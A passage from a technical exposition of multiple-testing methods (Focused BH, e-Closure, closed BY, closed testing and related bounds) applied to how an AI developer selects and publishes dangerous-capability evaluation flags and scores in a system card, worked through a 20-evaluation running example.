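In other words, stronger evidence and more flags never lead to a shorter published list. The individual flags on the list may change.

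Theorem 1 of Katsevich and colleagues states that Focused BH keeps the FDR of the published set at or below q if the p-values are valid and either of these conditions holds:

- The p-values are PRDS (the form of positive dependence that BH needs) and the filter is monotonic.
- The p-value of each true null is independent of all the others, and the filter is either monotonic or a fixed filter applied after stable screening.

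Screening means using the p-values to decide which evaluations are eligible for publication. It is stable if changing one eligible evaluation's p-value, while keeping it eligible, never changes which others are eligible.

The proof builds on Blanchard and Roquain (2008), in *Two simple sufficient conditions for FDR control*, who separate what the procedure must do from what the p-values must satisfy. The procedure must return a self-consistent set, one in which every p-value is at most q|U|/m. Focused BH always does, because its cutoff t satisfies mt/|U| ≤ q, and every published p-value is at most t. If N is the set of true nulls, it follows that

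$$\mathrm{FDR}(U)=\sum_{i\in N}\mathrm{E}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}\{i\in U\}}{|U|}\right]\le\sum_{i\in N}\mathrm{E}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}\{p_i\le q|U|/m\}}{|U|}\right]$$

where the indicator **1** equals one if the condition in braces holds and zero otherwise, and an empty set contributes zero.

If |U| were a constant u, each term would be the probability that pᵢ is at most qu/m, divided by u. For a valid p-value this is at most q/m, so the m₀ terms would add up to at most (m₀/m)q. But |U| depends on the data, including pᵢ. The bound could fail if the published list tended to shrink when a true null had a small p-value, because the false flag would then make up a larger share of the list.

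A monotonic filter prevents a lower p-value from shortening the published list. When any p-value falls, the flagged set at a given cutoff stays the same or grows, so the filter leaves at least as many flags and the estimated false discovery proportion does not rise. The old cutoff therefore still qualifies.

If the p-values are independent and all except pᵢ are held fixed, |U| depends only on pᵢ and never increases as pᵢ rises. Let x be the largest value of pᵢ that satisfies pᵢ ≤ q|U|/m. The condition holds only if pᵢ is at most x, which has probability at most x. In that case |U| is at least its value at x, which is at least mx/q. The term is therefore at most x × q/(mx) = q/m, as required. Blanchard and Roquain show that the same bound holds under PRDS, because a small p-value for a true null then never makes a short list more likely.

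Fixed filters and stable screening need a different argument. With either, as long as evaluation i stays on the published list, changing its p-value doesn't change the list's length. Given the other p-values, |U| is then effectively constant, and the simple bound applies. This argument requires the p-values to be independent, because under dependence a change in pᵢ would also give information about the others.

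### Which publication rules qualify

The theorem sorts plausible publication rules as follows.

| Publication rule | Monotonic? | Proof covers |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out a list of evaluations fixed before the run | yes | PRDS or independence |
| Publish the k most severe flags, or all of them if there are fewer | yes | PRDS or independence |
| Publish the strongest flag in each domain | yes | PRDS or independence |
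| Replace three or more flags in a domain with one summary entry | no | independence only |
| Publish flags with p-values below a tenth of the battery's average | no | neither |
| Let a committee veto flags after seeing the results | no declared filter | neither |

The rule for the k most severe flags publishes k flags, or all of them if there are fewer than k, so adding flags cannot reduce the number published. The one-per-domain rule publishes one flag for each domain that has any, so adding flags cannot reduce that number either. Katsevich and colleagues prove this for the equivalent rule in genetics, where researchers report the strongest marker in each block of correlated markers.

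Summary entries break monotonicity. In the running example, suppose the strongest flag in a domain replaces the group once the domain has three flags. At a cutoff of 0.001 there are two cyber flags and one in biology, so the report has three entries. At 0.003 there is a third cyber flag, the cyber flags collapse into one entry, and the report has only two. Adding a flag has shortened the list, so the proof for PRDS no longer applies. The FDR may still be at most q, but nobody has proved it. The rule still has a guarantee if the evaluations are independent. *Multiple testing for modern data* (Katsevich, 2019) states that, for independent tests, it is enough that the length of the published list depends only on the flagged set.

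The rule based on the average fails both conditions. If the p-values of unflagged evaluations fall, the average falls too, and a flag whose p-value was below a tenth of the average may no longer meet that threshold. The list can therefore shrink as the evidence gets stronger. The screening isn't stable either, because a change in one flag's p-value changes the average that all the others are compared with.

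Katsevich distinguishes automatic curation, where a rule filters the results, from manual curation, where experts review the results and decide. A committee veto is manual. Focused BH requires the number of flags that would remain at every cutoff, which a committee that only reacts to the final list does not supply. Applying the veto after Focused BH brings back the original problem. Suppose the procedure returns three flags, in cyber, biology and autonomy, and the committee drops cyber and biology because earlier models already had those capabilities. Only the autonomy flag remains, and its p-value of 0.008 exceeds the limit of 0.005 for a single flag. Xu and colleagues explain that discarding flags afterwards is safe only if the guarantee already covered the smaller set.

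A weaker guarantee is available if the flags that survive the veto form a self-consistent set. *The FDR-Linking Theorem* (Su, 2018) proves that any procedure that returns only such sets has an FDR of at most q + q ln(1/q) when the true nulls' p-values are positively dependent among themselves. At q = 0.10, this bound is about 33%.

A committee can have more freedom if the developer fixes in advance how many flags to publish and lets the committee choose which ones. The proof of Theorem 1 uses only the length of the list that the filter produces, so it doesn't matter how the committee picks the flags. Suppose the developer declares that it will publish three flags, or all of them if there are fewer. In the running example the cutoff is again 0.012, and the committee may publish any three of the six flags, even after seeing every result. This is safe because Focused BH never uses a cutoff above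 0.015 with this rule, and at 0.015 the expected number of false flags is at most 0.3, a tenth of three.

A committee could choose which flag represents each domain, and might pass over the strongest one if its details would be too useful to an attacker. It could not leave out a flagged domain, because the list would then be shorter than the declared rule requires.

A developer may also want to publish only the flags that a second run confirms. This can be a valid filter if the second run uses fresh questions, so that its random errors are independent of those in the first. Given the second run's results, the filter keeps only the flagged evaluations that are on a fixed list, so it is monotonic. The developer must define in advance what counts as confirmation. It needs to repeat only the evaluations that BH flags, since Focused BH never uses a higher cutoff than BH. Expert readings of the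 first run's transcripts don't qualify in the same way, because the same lucky answers affect both the transcripts and the p-values.

### Broad and narrow evaluations

Some batteries test a broad hypothesis for each domain as well as narrow ones for particular skills. The theorem also covers these batteries if the p-value of each broad hypothesis comes from the Simes test, the narrow p-values are PRDS and the filter is monotonic. The Simes test multiplies the kth smallest of a domain's n narrow p-values by n/k, for each k, and takes the smallest result. For the five cyber evaluations in the running example, the Simes p-value for "the model exceeds none of the cyber thresholds" is 5 × 0.0001 = 0.0005.

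Katsevich and colleagues show that their filter for disease codes, which keeps only the flags with no other flag below them, is monotonic when each narrow hypothesis belongs to only one broad one. But an evaluation of self-spreading malware might belong to both cyber and autonomy. If both broad hypotheses are already flagged, adding the malware flag replaces two published entries with one.

Their supplement avoids this problem by letting filters give each flag a weight between zero and one. The error rate is then the expected share of the total weight on false flags, and the total weight replaces |U(t)| in the algorithm. For hierarchies, they describe a weighting that stays monotonic even when a narrow hypothesis belongs to several broad ones.

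Weights also suit reports that give some findings more prominence than others. Suppose the developer describes the strongest flag in each domain in full, with a weight of 1, and lists every other flag in an appendix, with a weight of 0.5. At a cutoff of 0.030 there are eight flags in four domains, for a total weight of 4 + 4 × 0.5 = 6. The estimate is 20 × 0.030/6 = 0.10, which just qualifies. The developer can now publish the chemistry flag in full, along with four flags in the appendix. However, the guarantee is different, because a false flag in the appendix now counts half as much as one in the main text.

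### A stricter version for any filter

For filters that satisfy neither condition, or p-values with unknown dependence, the supplement gives a version called Focused Reshaped BH. It replaces the estimate with

$$\frac{mt}{\beta(|U(t)|)},\qquad \beta(r)=\sum_{k\le r}k\,\nu(k)$$

where ν is any probability distribution over the numbers 1 to m that the developer fixes in advance. The shape function β(r) is never larger than r, so the procedure undercounts the published flags and becomes stricter. In return, the FDR is at most q for every filter and every form of dependence.

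Setting ν(k) proportional to 1/k gives Benjamini and Yekutieli's correction, which lowers the effective target for 20 evaluations from 10% to about 2.8%. In the running example, with one flag per domain, the cutoff falls to 0.001 and the developer publishes two flags, cyber (p = 0.0001) and biology (p = 0.001).

Applying the same filter to Holm's four flags leaves the same two flags, and the developer need not declare the filter or assume anything about dependence. Katsevich and colleagues themselves suggest that controlling the FWER may be simpler if dependence is a major concern. Holm seems the better choice when the battery is small and the published list is short. Benjamini and Yekutieli's correction allows a p-value above the Bonferroni limit only when the published list has at least four flags.

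A developer that can predict the length of its list can choose a better ν, which Blanchard and Roquain compare to a prior on the number of rejections. If the developer puts all of ν's weight on three, β is 3 for lists of three or more flags and 0 for shorter ones. The cutoff in the running example returns to 0.012, and the developer publishes the same three flags as with ordinary Focused BH, now without any assumption about dependence. But if only one or two domains had produced flags, the developer could not have published any of them, however strong the evidence, which would be hard to defend for dangerous capabilities.

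### A full list for a regulator and a short one for the public

Focused BH produces a flagged set before it applies the filter for the last time. In the running example, this set contains six evaluations, and the public sees three of them. Theorem 2 of Katsevich and colleagues states that the FDR of this unfiltered set is also at most q if the p-values are PRDS and the filter is monotonic, or if the p-values are independent and the number of flags left after filtering depends only on the flagged set.

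A developer could therefore give a regulator all six flags, with details that would be unsafe to publish, and give the public only the strongest flag in each domain. Both lists would have an FDR of at most 10%, and the regulator could check that applying the declared rule to the full list produces the public one.

Under Focused BH, the regulator's list would be shorter than the ten flags from ordinary BH. The developer could instead run BH for the regulator and Focused BH for the public, since each list would have its own FDR guarantee. The regulator would then also see the flags at 0.021, 0.030, 0.041 and 0.048, which may matter more to the regulator than one consistent cutoff. But filtering the regulator's list would no longer produce the public list. The regulator would see a chemistry flag while the public report had none, even though the rule is to publish one flag per domain, and the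 developer would have to explain why.

The supplement extends the idea to several audiences with different filters. Multi-Focus BH uses the largest cutoff at which every filter's estimate is within that filter's target. If the p-values are PRDS and all the filters are monotonic, the FDR of each filtered list is also within its target.

These limits hold for each list separately, so they don't cover a developer who prepares several lists, looks at them and publishes the most convenient one. To choose among the lists from L filters declared in advance, the developer must run Multi-Focus BH with a target of q/L for each filter. The expected value of the highest FDP among the L lists is then at most the sum of their FDRs, which is at most q.

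In the running example, suppose the developer wants to decide later between publishing the full list and publishing one flag per domain. The target for each becomes 0.05. Under the one-per-domain filter, the autonomy result at 0.008 has an estimate of 0.053, just above the target, so the cutoff is 0.003. The full list has four flags and the filtered list has two. Holm's procedure flags the same four and allows any choice among them, so the developer gains nothing here by limiting itself to two filters. Katsevich and colleagues expect an advantage when there are few filters and many real effects.

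### Recovering lost flags

Focused BH dropped the chemistry flag because its numerator allows for false flags that may not exist or that the filter would remove. A developer can reduce this conservatism in several ways, some backed by stronger proofs than others.

The simplest option is to shrink the battery before the run, which lowers m. In their genetic study, Katsevich and colleagues dropped diseases with fewer than 50 recorded cases because those tests had little power. They did not need to correct for this because the choice did not use the genetic data. A developer could likewise drop evaluations that are too short to give a small p-value. This is also the better way to handle evaluations the developer knows it will never publish, such as the ten obvious ones, because removing them beforehand doubles Focused BH's limits for the rest.

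Another option is to estimate the number of true nulls. The adaptive version in the supplement replaces m with

$$\hat m_0=\frac{1+\#\{j:p_j>\lambda\}}{1-\lambda}$$

for a value of λ fixed in advance, and allows no cutoff above λ. True nulls produce p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, while real effects rarely produce large ones, so the number of large p-values indicates how many nulls are true. In the running example, five p-values exceed 0.5, so λ = 0.5 gives an estimate of 6/0.5 = 12 true nulls. At t = 0.030 the estimated FDP falls from 0.15 to 12 × 0.030/4 = 0.09, and the developer can publish the chemistry flag after all.

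The proof that this version controls the FDR covers only independent p-values. The developer that uses it to publish the chemistry flag is therefore assuming independence, which is doubtful if the evaluations share a grader or prompts.

#### Resampling

The numerator can also account for the filter directly. Katsevich and colleagues suggest generating many artificial sets of p-values in which every null hypothesis is true, applying the filter to each set at cutoff t, and replacing mt with the average number of flags that survive. In genetics, researchers can often generate these sets by shuffling the data. A developer could simulate models that sit exactly at each threshold, if it can also reproduce the dependence between evaluations.

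The gain depends on the filter and on how strongly the evaluations within a domain depend on each other. If the five evaluations in each domain are independent, the average number of domains with a flag at t = 0.030 is 4(1 − 0.97⁵), or about 0.57. This is barely below mt = 0.60, and the chemistry flag still fails. If the evaluations in a domain are almost perfectly positively correlated when their nulls are true, the average is closer to 4 × 0.030 = 0.12. The estimated FDP is then 0.03, and the chemistry flag passes easily.

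The resampling version controlled the FDR in Katsevich and colleagues' simulations, and they conjecture that it does so more generally, but they have no proof. They show that the new numerator is large enough on average under two conditions, though this does not establish FDR control. Shuffling must preserve the distribution of the true nulls' p-values, and whether the filter keeps a true null must depend only on the p-values of true nulls.

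Problems can arise when real effects help false flags pass the filter, as in this constructed case. Suppose the developer publishes a flag only if its domain contains at least one other flag. The model far exceeds one threshold in each of the four domains, and the other 16 null hypotheses are true and independent. In the artificial data, where every null is true, a false flag rarely shares its domain with another flag, so an average of only about 0.2 false flags pass the filter at a cutoff of 0.052, compared with mt = 1.04. In the real data, each false flag shares its domain with an obvious true flag and therefore passes the filter.

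As a result, a single p-value of 0.052 or less among the 16 true nulls is enough for publication, because the list then has two flags and an estimated FDP of 0.2/2 = 0.10. At least one of the 16 p-values falls this low in 57% of repetitions, and at least half of the published flags are then false. The FDR is therefore at least 28%, although the target is 10%. The filter is monotonic, so ordinary Focused BH would keep the FDR within the target.

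#### Weighted Focused BH

Bogomolov and Nandi (2025), in *Leveraging the group structure of hypotheses for more powerful multiple testing*, multiply each p-value by a weight before running Focused BH. A weight below one makes an evaluation easier to flag, and a weight above one makes it harder. The weights may depend on the data, but each must never fall when a p-value rises, and together they must satisfy

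$$\sum_{i\in N}\mathrm{E}\left[\frac{1}{w_i(p_{0,i})}\right]\le m$$

where p₀,ᵢ is the list of p-values with the ith one set to zero. This prevents the developer from making every evaluation easier to flag without justification. If these conditions hold, the filter is monotonic and the p-values are valid and independent, the FDR of the published set is at most q.

Weights fixed before the run satisfy the condition if 1/w sums to m over the whole battery. Suppose the developer is most concerned about chemistry and gives each of the five chemistry evaluations a weight of 0.5 and each of the other 15 a weight of 1.5. The sum is 5 × 2 + 15 × 2/3 = 20, as required. The chemistry p-value of 0.030 becomes 0.015, and the developer publishes one flag in each of the four domains under the weighted procedure. A developer that chose these weights after seeing the chemistry result would have no guarantee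 of false discovery rate control.

With data-dependent weights, the procedure estimates the share of true nulls within each group and gives more weight to groups where that share seems low. This can help considerably when real effects cluster. In a microbe study with 41 hypotheses arranged in a family tree, Bogomolov and Nandi published a finding only if everything above it in the tree was also a finding. At a target false discovery rate of 20%, Focused BH kept 21 findings and the weighted version kept 23, the same 23 that remained when they simply filtered BH's output.

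In the running example, such weights could make matters worse for chemistry. With five evaluations in each domain and λ = 0.5, any domain with two p-values above 0.5 gets a weight of at least 1.2. Chemistry is likely to be such a domain because it has only one flag, while the cyber evaluations, which need no help, would get a weight below one. Estimates from groups of five are also unreliable, and Bogomolov and Nandi let researchers set a minimum group size below which the procedure does not use them. The developer must still declare the filter in advance, so the weights can recover power without giving it any more freedom to choose its flags later.

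## Methods that allow the choice after the results are seen

Focused BH protects readers only if the developer fixes its publication rule before the run, which can be impractical. A safety team may not know which results would help an attacker until it has read the transcripts, and a committee may want to weigh findings that nobody anticipated when the rule was written. The developer then needs a guarantee that covers every list it might choose. To be free to publish any subset of the flags, it must control the familywise error rate, but it may accept fewer permitted lists or a different kind of statement about the list it picks. Katsevich describes a spectrum in which giving the researcher more freedom makes the guarantee more conservative.

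### E-values and the e-Closure principle

An e-value is a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most one when the null hypothesis is true. For example, a statistic that equals 10 if an evaluation's p-value is at most 0.10, and 0 otherwise, is an e-value. If the null is true, the p-value is at most 0.10 no more than 10% of the time, so the statistic's expected value is at most 10 × 0.10 = 1. Large e-values are evidence against the null, because a non-negative statistic with an expected value of at most one reaches 1/α with probability at most α.

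E-values suit this problem because e-values and the FDR are both defined using expected values. They are also easy to combine, because the average of several e-values is still an e-value no matter how the evaluations depend on one another.

The e-Closure principle of Xu and colleagues needs an e-value e_S for every non-empty set S of evaluations. It tests the hypothesis that the model exceeds none of the thresholds in S. The developer may publish a list U if

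$$e_S\ \ge\ \frac{1}{q}\cdot\frac{|U\cap S|}{|U|}\qquad\text{for every } S$$

Each S can be read as a scenario in which the true nulls are exactly the evaluations in S. The fraction |U∩S|/|U| is then the share of the list that would be false discoveries. The larger this share, the more evidence the condition requires against the scenario. A battery of 20 evaluations has 1,048,575 scenarios, but the methods below use shortcuts to avoid checking each one.

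The proof takes only a few lines. One scenario is correct, namely the set N of true nulls. Every permitted list satisfies the condition for S = N, so

$$\max_{U\ \text{permitted}}\mathrm{FDP}(U)\ \le\ q\,e_N$$

The expected value of e_N is at most one, so the expected value of the left-hand side is at most q. This is simultaneous FDR control, so the developer may choose any permitted list after seeing all the results.

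Xu and colleagues also prove the converse, that every method with simultaneous FDR control fits this principle. For any such method, let e_S be the largest false share that any of its lists would have in scenario S, divided by q. These e_S are valid e-values, and every list the method allows meets the condition. How much choice a developer gets therefore depends on how good its e-values are.

### BH permits only the full list

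The natural e-value for BH is m/(q|R|) for a flagged evaluation and 0 for any other. In the running example, each of the ten flags has an e-value of 20/(0.10 × 10) = 20. The e-value for a set S is the average over its members, or 20|R∩S|/|S|. For the full list of ten flags, the condition requires this average to be at least |R∩S|/(0.10 × 10) = |R∩S|. S has at most 20 members, so the average is always large enough and the full list always passes.

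Now suppose a committee drops the chemistry flag and keeps the other nine. Suppose also that those nine flags are all false and the ten unflagged nulls are true, so that chemistry was the only real finding. Because every published flag would be false, the condition requires an e-value of 1/0.10 = 10. The actual value is 20 × 9/19, or about 9.5, so the list of nine fails.

Xu and colleagues prove that, with these e-values, BH permits only the empty list and the full list of flagged evaluations. But if BH flags the entire battery, every subset passes. The proof covers only this choice of e-values, so it doesn't rule out another choice that would permit more.

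Goeman found better e-values, which can produce more flags but don't give the developer more choice. His procedure, closed BH, never flags fewer evaluations than BH, and it flags more when some p-values are far enough below their limits to compensate for weaker ones. In one published dataset of 34 tests, BH at q = 0.10 flags 12 and closed BH flags 15. But its non-empty permitted lists all have the same length, so a developer can at most swap one flag for another evaluation with a similar p-value. The developer can't go back to BH's shorter list after seeing the longer one. Goeman calls this amount of choice "essentially negligible".

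In the running example, closed BH flags the same ten evaluations as BH. It permits no other non-empty list, because one of its conditions requires ten p-values of 0.05 or less and the battery has exactly ten such p-values.

### Choosing under any dependence

A developer that wants to choose which flags to publish after seeing the results has to accept a stricter test. Under Holm's procedure, it can publish any subset of four flags, but it cannot publish the autonomy or chemistry flags.

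Benjamini and Yekutieli's correction, which divides q by c_m = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, leaves the same four flags. Xu and colleagues improve on it with a procedure they call closed BY, which uses the following e-values for a set of size s:

$$e_S=\frac{1}{q}\sum_{i\in S,\ c_s p_i\le q}\frac{1}{\lceil s\,c_s\,p_i/q\rceil}$$

The brackets round up to the next whole number. To see that this is an e-value, write it as the average over S of terms equal to s/(qj), where j is the rounded number. The rule divides the range from 0 to q/c_s into s steps, each of width q/(s c_s), and j is the step that contains the p-value. If the null is true and the p-value is uniform, the expected value of one term is

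$$\sum_{j=1}^{s}\frac{s}{qj}\cdot\frac{q}{s\,c_s}=\frac{1}{c_s}\sum_{j=1}^{s}\frac1j=1$$

Averaging preserves this under any dependence.

These e-values imply that *the developer may publish any list U in which every p-value is at most q|U|/(m c_m).* For such a list, each flag in both U and S adds at least 1/|U| to the sum, because s c_s is at most m c_m. The sum is therefore at least |U∩S|/|U|, as the condition requires.

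In the running example, the limit on each published p-value is about 0.0014 times the number of flags published. The developer cannot publish the cyber flag with a p-value of 0.003 alone or in a pair, where the limit is 0.0028. It can publish that flag with the two flags that have the smallest p-values, because the limit for three flags is 0.0042.

The simple rule is sufficient but not necessary, and the full closed BY condition permits more. Checking it on the battery gives these lists.

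| Flags published | Limit under the simple rule | Lists that closed BY permits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0014 | any one of the three smallest p-values (up to 0.001) |
| 2 | 0.0028 | any two of the four smallest (up to 0.003) |
| 3 | 0.0042 | any three of the four smallest (up to 0.003) |
| 4 | 0.0056 | any four of the five smallest (up to 0.008) |
| 5 | 0.0069 | any five of the six smallest (up to 0.012) |
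| 6 | 0.0083 | the six smallest (up to 0.012) |

The developer can choose from 25 lists, and the longest has six flags, two more than Holm's procedure gives. Neither method requires an assumption about dependence. Holm's procedure is still better for a developer that wants to publish only the cyber flag at 0.003.

Under closed BY, a developer can publish a weak flag only alongside other flags. The autonomy flag (p = 0.008) may appear only with at least three stronger flags or in a list of five or six, so the developer can't publish just one flag each in cyber, biology and autonomy. It could publish those three plus a second cyber flag. The strong flags dilute the weak one, as they did in the selective BH reports that misled readers, but closed BY requires the strong flags to be on the published list.

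Closed BY also supports a two-tier report. The developer can list all six flags and mark the three that may appear alone as more certain, because those three have an FWER of at most 10%. Xu and colleagues prove that the developer may choose between the FDR and the FWER, or report both, after seeing the results.

Readers can verify the six-flag list without trusting the developer's account of how it chose the flags. They need only q, m and the six p-values, because this list would pass even if every unpublished p-value were 1. A reader of a Focused BH report would also need proof that the developer declared its rule in advance.

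Closed BY still flags fewer evaluations than BH. Xu and colleagues compared the procedures on six datasets. In the smallest, with 15 tests and q = 0.10, the original Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure flagged three, closed BY flagged five and BH flagged nine. In the largest, with 7,128 tests, they flagged 743, 799 and 1,605, respectively.

### Self-consistent lists at a lower level

Su's theorem also allows a committee to choose its list after seeing the results. Su's FDR bound of q′(1 + ln(1/q′)) still holds for any list U that is self-consistent at level q′, meaning that no p-value in U exceeds q′|U|/m. Xu and colleagues credit Fischer and colleagues with pointing out this use in 2024.

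The theorem requires positive dependence only among the p-values of the true nulls. Su regards this as a major advantage over PRDS, since researchers often know something about how their tests behave under the null but rarely know how the p-values for real effects relate to those of the true nulls. The drawback is the logarithmic factor, which Su shows is unavoidable under this assumption.

To bring the bound down to 10%, the developer must use q′ = 0.0205, about a fifth of the target. The limit in the running example is then about 0.0010 per published flag. This allows the same four flags as Holm's procedure but gives the developer less freedom to choose among them. Xu and colleagues' improved version of the method also allows no more than four flags in this example.

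Su's method is of little use for a battery of this size. It divides the target by about 4.9 regardless of the number of tests. The simple rule for closed BY needs no assumption about dependence and divides the target by c_m, which is only 3.6 for 20 tests. Su's divisor is smaller only when there are at least 75 tests.

### Choosing the error rate afterwards

The chemistry flag is on none of these lists. Raising q until it appears would invalidate ordinary BH, but e-values allow a version of this. Fischer and Sechidis (2025), in *Choosing the nominal level post-hoc with knockoffs using e-values*, explain that a developer may choose both the level and the list after seeing the data, provided that the e-values themselves do not depend on the level. If q̃ is the level it chooses and U is a list permitted at that level, then

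$$\mathrm{E}\left[\frac{\mathrm{FDP}(U)}{\tilde q}\right]\le 1$$

This is ordinary FDR control when the level is fixed in advance. If the level depends on the data, the guarantee is that the ratio of the false share to the reported level is at most one on average. A developer that reports a low level in one repetition and a high level in another therefore makes a stronger claim in the first.

Running BH at many levels and reporting the most flattering result doesn't satisfy this condition. Suppose every null is true, the p-values are independent and uniform, and the developer reports the smallest level, q̃, at which BH flags anything. Every published flag is then false, so the ratio is 1/q̃. Because q̃ is uniform between 0 and 1, the expected value of this ratio is infinite.

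The e-values for closed BY contain q, so the developer has to set q beforehand, say at 0.10, and keep it there while varying the level it reports. In the running example, it could then publish the six smallest p-values and report a level of 8.3% instead of 10%, or publish the eight smallest, including chemistry at 0.030, and report 16.3%. Both reports are valid under any dependence among the p-values.

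Fischer and Sechidis tested the idea on knockoffs, a method that finds relevant variables by comparing each candidate variable with an artificial copy. In 2,000 simulated runs with three relevant variables and a target level of 20%, the ordinary method found nothing in 1,490. In those runs, choosing the level afterwards found 3.27 variables on average, at an average level of 31%. In the other 510 runs, it made the same discoveries as the ordinary method and could report a lower level, 17.8% on average.

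### How many flags on the list are true?

A developer can choose any list of flags to publish if, instead of keeping the false share below a fixed limit, it reports a minimum number of true flags in the list, with a stated level of confidence. Goeman and Solari proposed this in their 2011 paper on exploratory research. Their method assigns a number d(U) to every possible list U. With probability at least 1 − α over repeated testing, every list U contains at least d(U) true flags.

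The bounds come from closed testing. For each set S, a local test with error rate α checks the hypothesis that all the nulls in S are true. Closed testing rejects this hypothesis only if the local tests reject S and every larger set that contains S.

The set N of true nulls is one of these sets, and its local test wrongly rejects it with probability at most α. When the test does not reject N, closed testing rejects no subset of N, because it rejects a set only if the local tests reject every set containing it. The false flags on any list U form a subset of N, so their number can't exceed the size of the largest subset of U that closed testing fails to reject. Subtracting that size from |U| gives d(U). The argument depends only on the test of N, so the bounds hold for all lists at once with probability at least 1 − α.

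Goeman, Meijer and colleagues (2016), in *Simultaneous Control of All False Discovery Proportions in Large-Scale Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, work out the case where each local test is a Simes test, which rejects S if its kth smallest p-value is at most kα/|S| for some k. Let h be the largest i for which the Simes test fails to reject the set of the i largest p-values in the battery. Then

$$d(U)=\max_{1\le u\le |U|}\Big(1-u+\#\{i\in U: p_i\le u\alpha/h\}\Big)$$

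In the running example with α = 0.10, the Simes test rejects the set of the 16 largest p-values because the second smallest of them, 0.012, is below its limit of 2 × 0.10/16 = 0.0125. It doesn't reject the set of the 15 largest, which are all above their limits. So h = 15, and the cutoff in the formula is 0.0067u.

For the ten BH flags, u = 1 counts the four p-values up to 0.0067 and gives 4. With u = 2, the cutoff rises to 0.0133 and the count to six, which gives 1 − 2 + 6 = 5. No larger u does better. *At 90% confidence, at least five of the ten flags are true.*

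The strongest flags in the four domains have p-values of 0.0001, 0.001, 0.008 and 0.030. Two of them count at u = 1 and three at u = 2, and both values of u give 2. So at least two of these four flags are true.

Closed testing gives a stronger guarantee than BH, so these numbers may look poor beside BH's 10%. In 90% of individual repetitions, closed testing limits the false share of every list, while BH limits only the average false share of one list over many repetitions.

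Closed testing shows that at least five of the six flags with the smallest p-values are true, and adding the other four flags doesn't raise that number. At 90% confidence, the false share is therefore at most 1/6 among the six and at most 1/2 among all ten, so a committee that wants a list with few errors could stop at six. Goeman and colleagues prove that a core set like these six always exists and lies within the BH flags.

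Closed testing can also show that a group contains a true flag without identifying which one. For the autonomy flag at 0.008 and the biology flag at 0.012, d(U) = 1, so at least one of the two is true. Neither passes alone, because the cutoff for a single flag is 0.0067. A developer could use this to publish a count for a group of sensitive evaluations while keeping their details private.

Readers can compute a slightly weaker bound themselves. Calculating h requires the unpublished p-values, but h is never larger than m, so readers can use m instead, which can only lower d(U). With m = 20, the cutoff is 0.005u. A reader who sees only the four domain representatives can still conclude that at least two of them are true, however the developer selected them. For all ten flags, the bound falls from five to four.

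The developer has to fix the confidence level before seeing the results, and the guarantee depends on it. At 95% confidence, the method guarantees that at least three of the ten flags are true. At 50%, it guarantees that all ten are true, but it could be wrong about at least one list in up to half of all repetitions.

The method assumes that the Simes test is valid for the set of true nulls, which holds under independence and some forms of positive dependence. Goeman and colleagues note that BH requires the same condition, so a developer that already relies on BH makes no additional assumption.

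### Cutoffs chosen afterwards

A common and less drastic form of selection is to keep the smallest p-values and decide after seeing them where to stop. Katsevich and Ramdas (2018), in *Simultaneous high-probability bounds on the false discovery proportion*, designed a bound for this case. With probability at least 1 − α, the number of false flags among the k smallest p-values is, for every k at once, at most

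$$\left\lfloor \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{\ln\big(1+\ln(1/\alpha)\big)}\,\big(1+m\,p_{(k)}\big)\right\rfloor$$

where p₍ₖ₎ is the kth smallest p-value and the brackets round down. BH's own estimate of the number of false flags at that cutoff is m p₍ₖ₎. The bound adds one to the estimate and multiplies the result by a constant, which is about 1.93 for α = 0.10. An older argument gives a bound that multiplies BH's estimate by 1/α, or 10, and would allow nine false flags among the ten.

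For all ten flags in the running example, the new bound on the number of false flags is 1.93 × (1 + 20 × 0.048) = 3.78, which rounds down to three. At least seven of the ten are therefore true at 90% confidence, compared with at least five from closed testing.

Katsevich and Ramdas mention that the bound extends to arbitrary lists. For any k, the bound limits the number of false flags among the k smallest p-values, and one can assume the worst and count every other flag on the list as false. Each k therefore gives a limit on the number of false flags on the list, and the smallest of these limits applies. The table compares the results with closed testing.

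| List chosen after seeing the results | True flags by closed testing, at least | True flags by Katsevich and Ramdas, at least |
|---|---|---|
| All ten flags | 5 | 7 |
| Seven smallest p-values | 5 | 5 |
| Six smallest | 5 | 4 |
| Four smallest | 4 | 2 |
| Strongest flag in each domain | 2 | 1 |
| The three biology flags | 1 | 0 |

The Katsevich and Ramdas bound is better for long lists and worse for short or scattered ones. Its constant alone exceeds one, so it always allows for at least one false flag and can't confirm a lone flag. It also assumes that the true nulls' p-values are independent of one another, which is doubtful for evaluations that share questions or a grader. The proof covers α up to 0.31, though numerical evidence suggests the bound holds for every α.

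A developer can't take the better number from each row of the table, because the two methods fail in different repetitions and the chance that at least one fails could be as high as 20%. To keep 90% confidence overall, the developer would have to run each method at 95%. *Large-scale simultaneous inference under dependence* (2021) cites a theorem that only bounds based on closed testing can be admissible. A bound is admissible if no other valid bound is always at least as good and sometimes better. In principle, then, some form of closed testing does at least as well as the Katsevich and Ramdas bound everywhere, but it would use local tests other than Simes.

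Katsevich and Ramdas measured how many discoveries are lost in exchange for this freedom in genetic data on half a million people in the UK Biobank, using a version of their bound for knockoffs. At an FDR of 10%, the original analysis linked 1,460 regions of the genome to platelet count. Requiring 95% confidence that at most 10% are false shrinks the list to 813. For diabetes, the list shrinks from 50 to zero, although 44 remain if the researcher accepts a false share of 20%. Small sets of discoveries therefore lose the largest share, and a battery of 20 evaluations is very small by comparison.

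### Scores as well as flags

Selection also distorts the scores in a system card. A developer that publishes its most striking results tends to publish scores raised by luck, and the ordinary confidence intervals for those scores will miss the model's true success rates too often.

In 2005 Benjamini and Yekutieli proposed limiting the false coverage rate, the expected share of published intervals that miss the true value. The remedy is to widen the intervals. If a developer publishes k results out of m, each interval should have a confidence level of

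$$1-\frac{kq}{m}$$

For four published results out of 20 and q = 0.10, this is 1 − 4 × 0.10/20 = 98%.

Suppose one of the four is a score of 48.44% on 156 questions, like Astra's on TroubleshootingBench. The usual normal approximation gives a 90% interval from 41.9% to 55.0%, and the 98% interval runs from 39.1% to 57.7%. Both intervals lie above the expert threshold of 36.4%.

The formula assumes that changing an evaluation's score does not change the number of evaluations published, as long as that evaluation stays on the published list. If the evaluations are also independent, the proof is short. Given all the other results, k is fixed whenever evaluation i is published, so its interval misses with probability at most kq/m. Dividing by the k published intervals leaves at most q/m, and the sum over the m evaluations is at most q.

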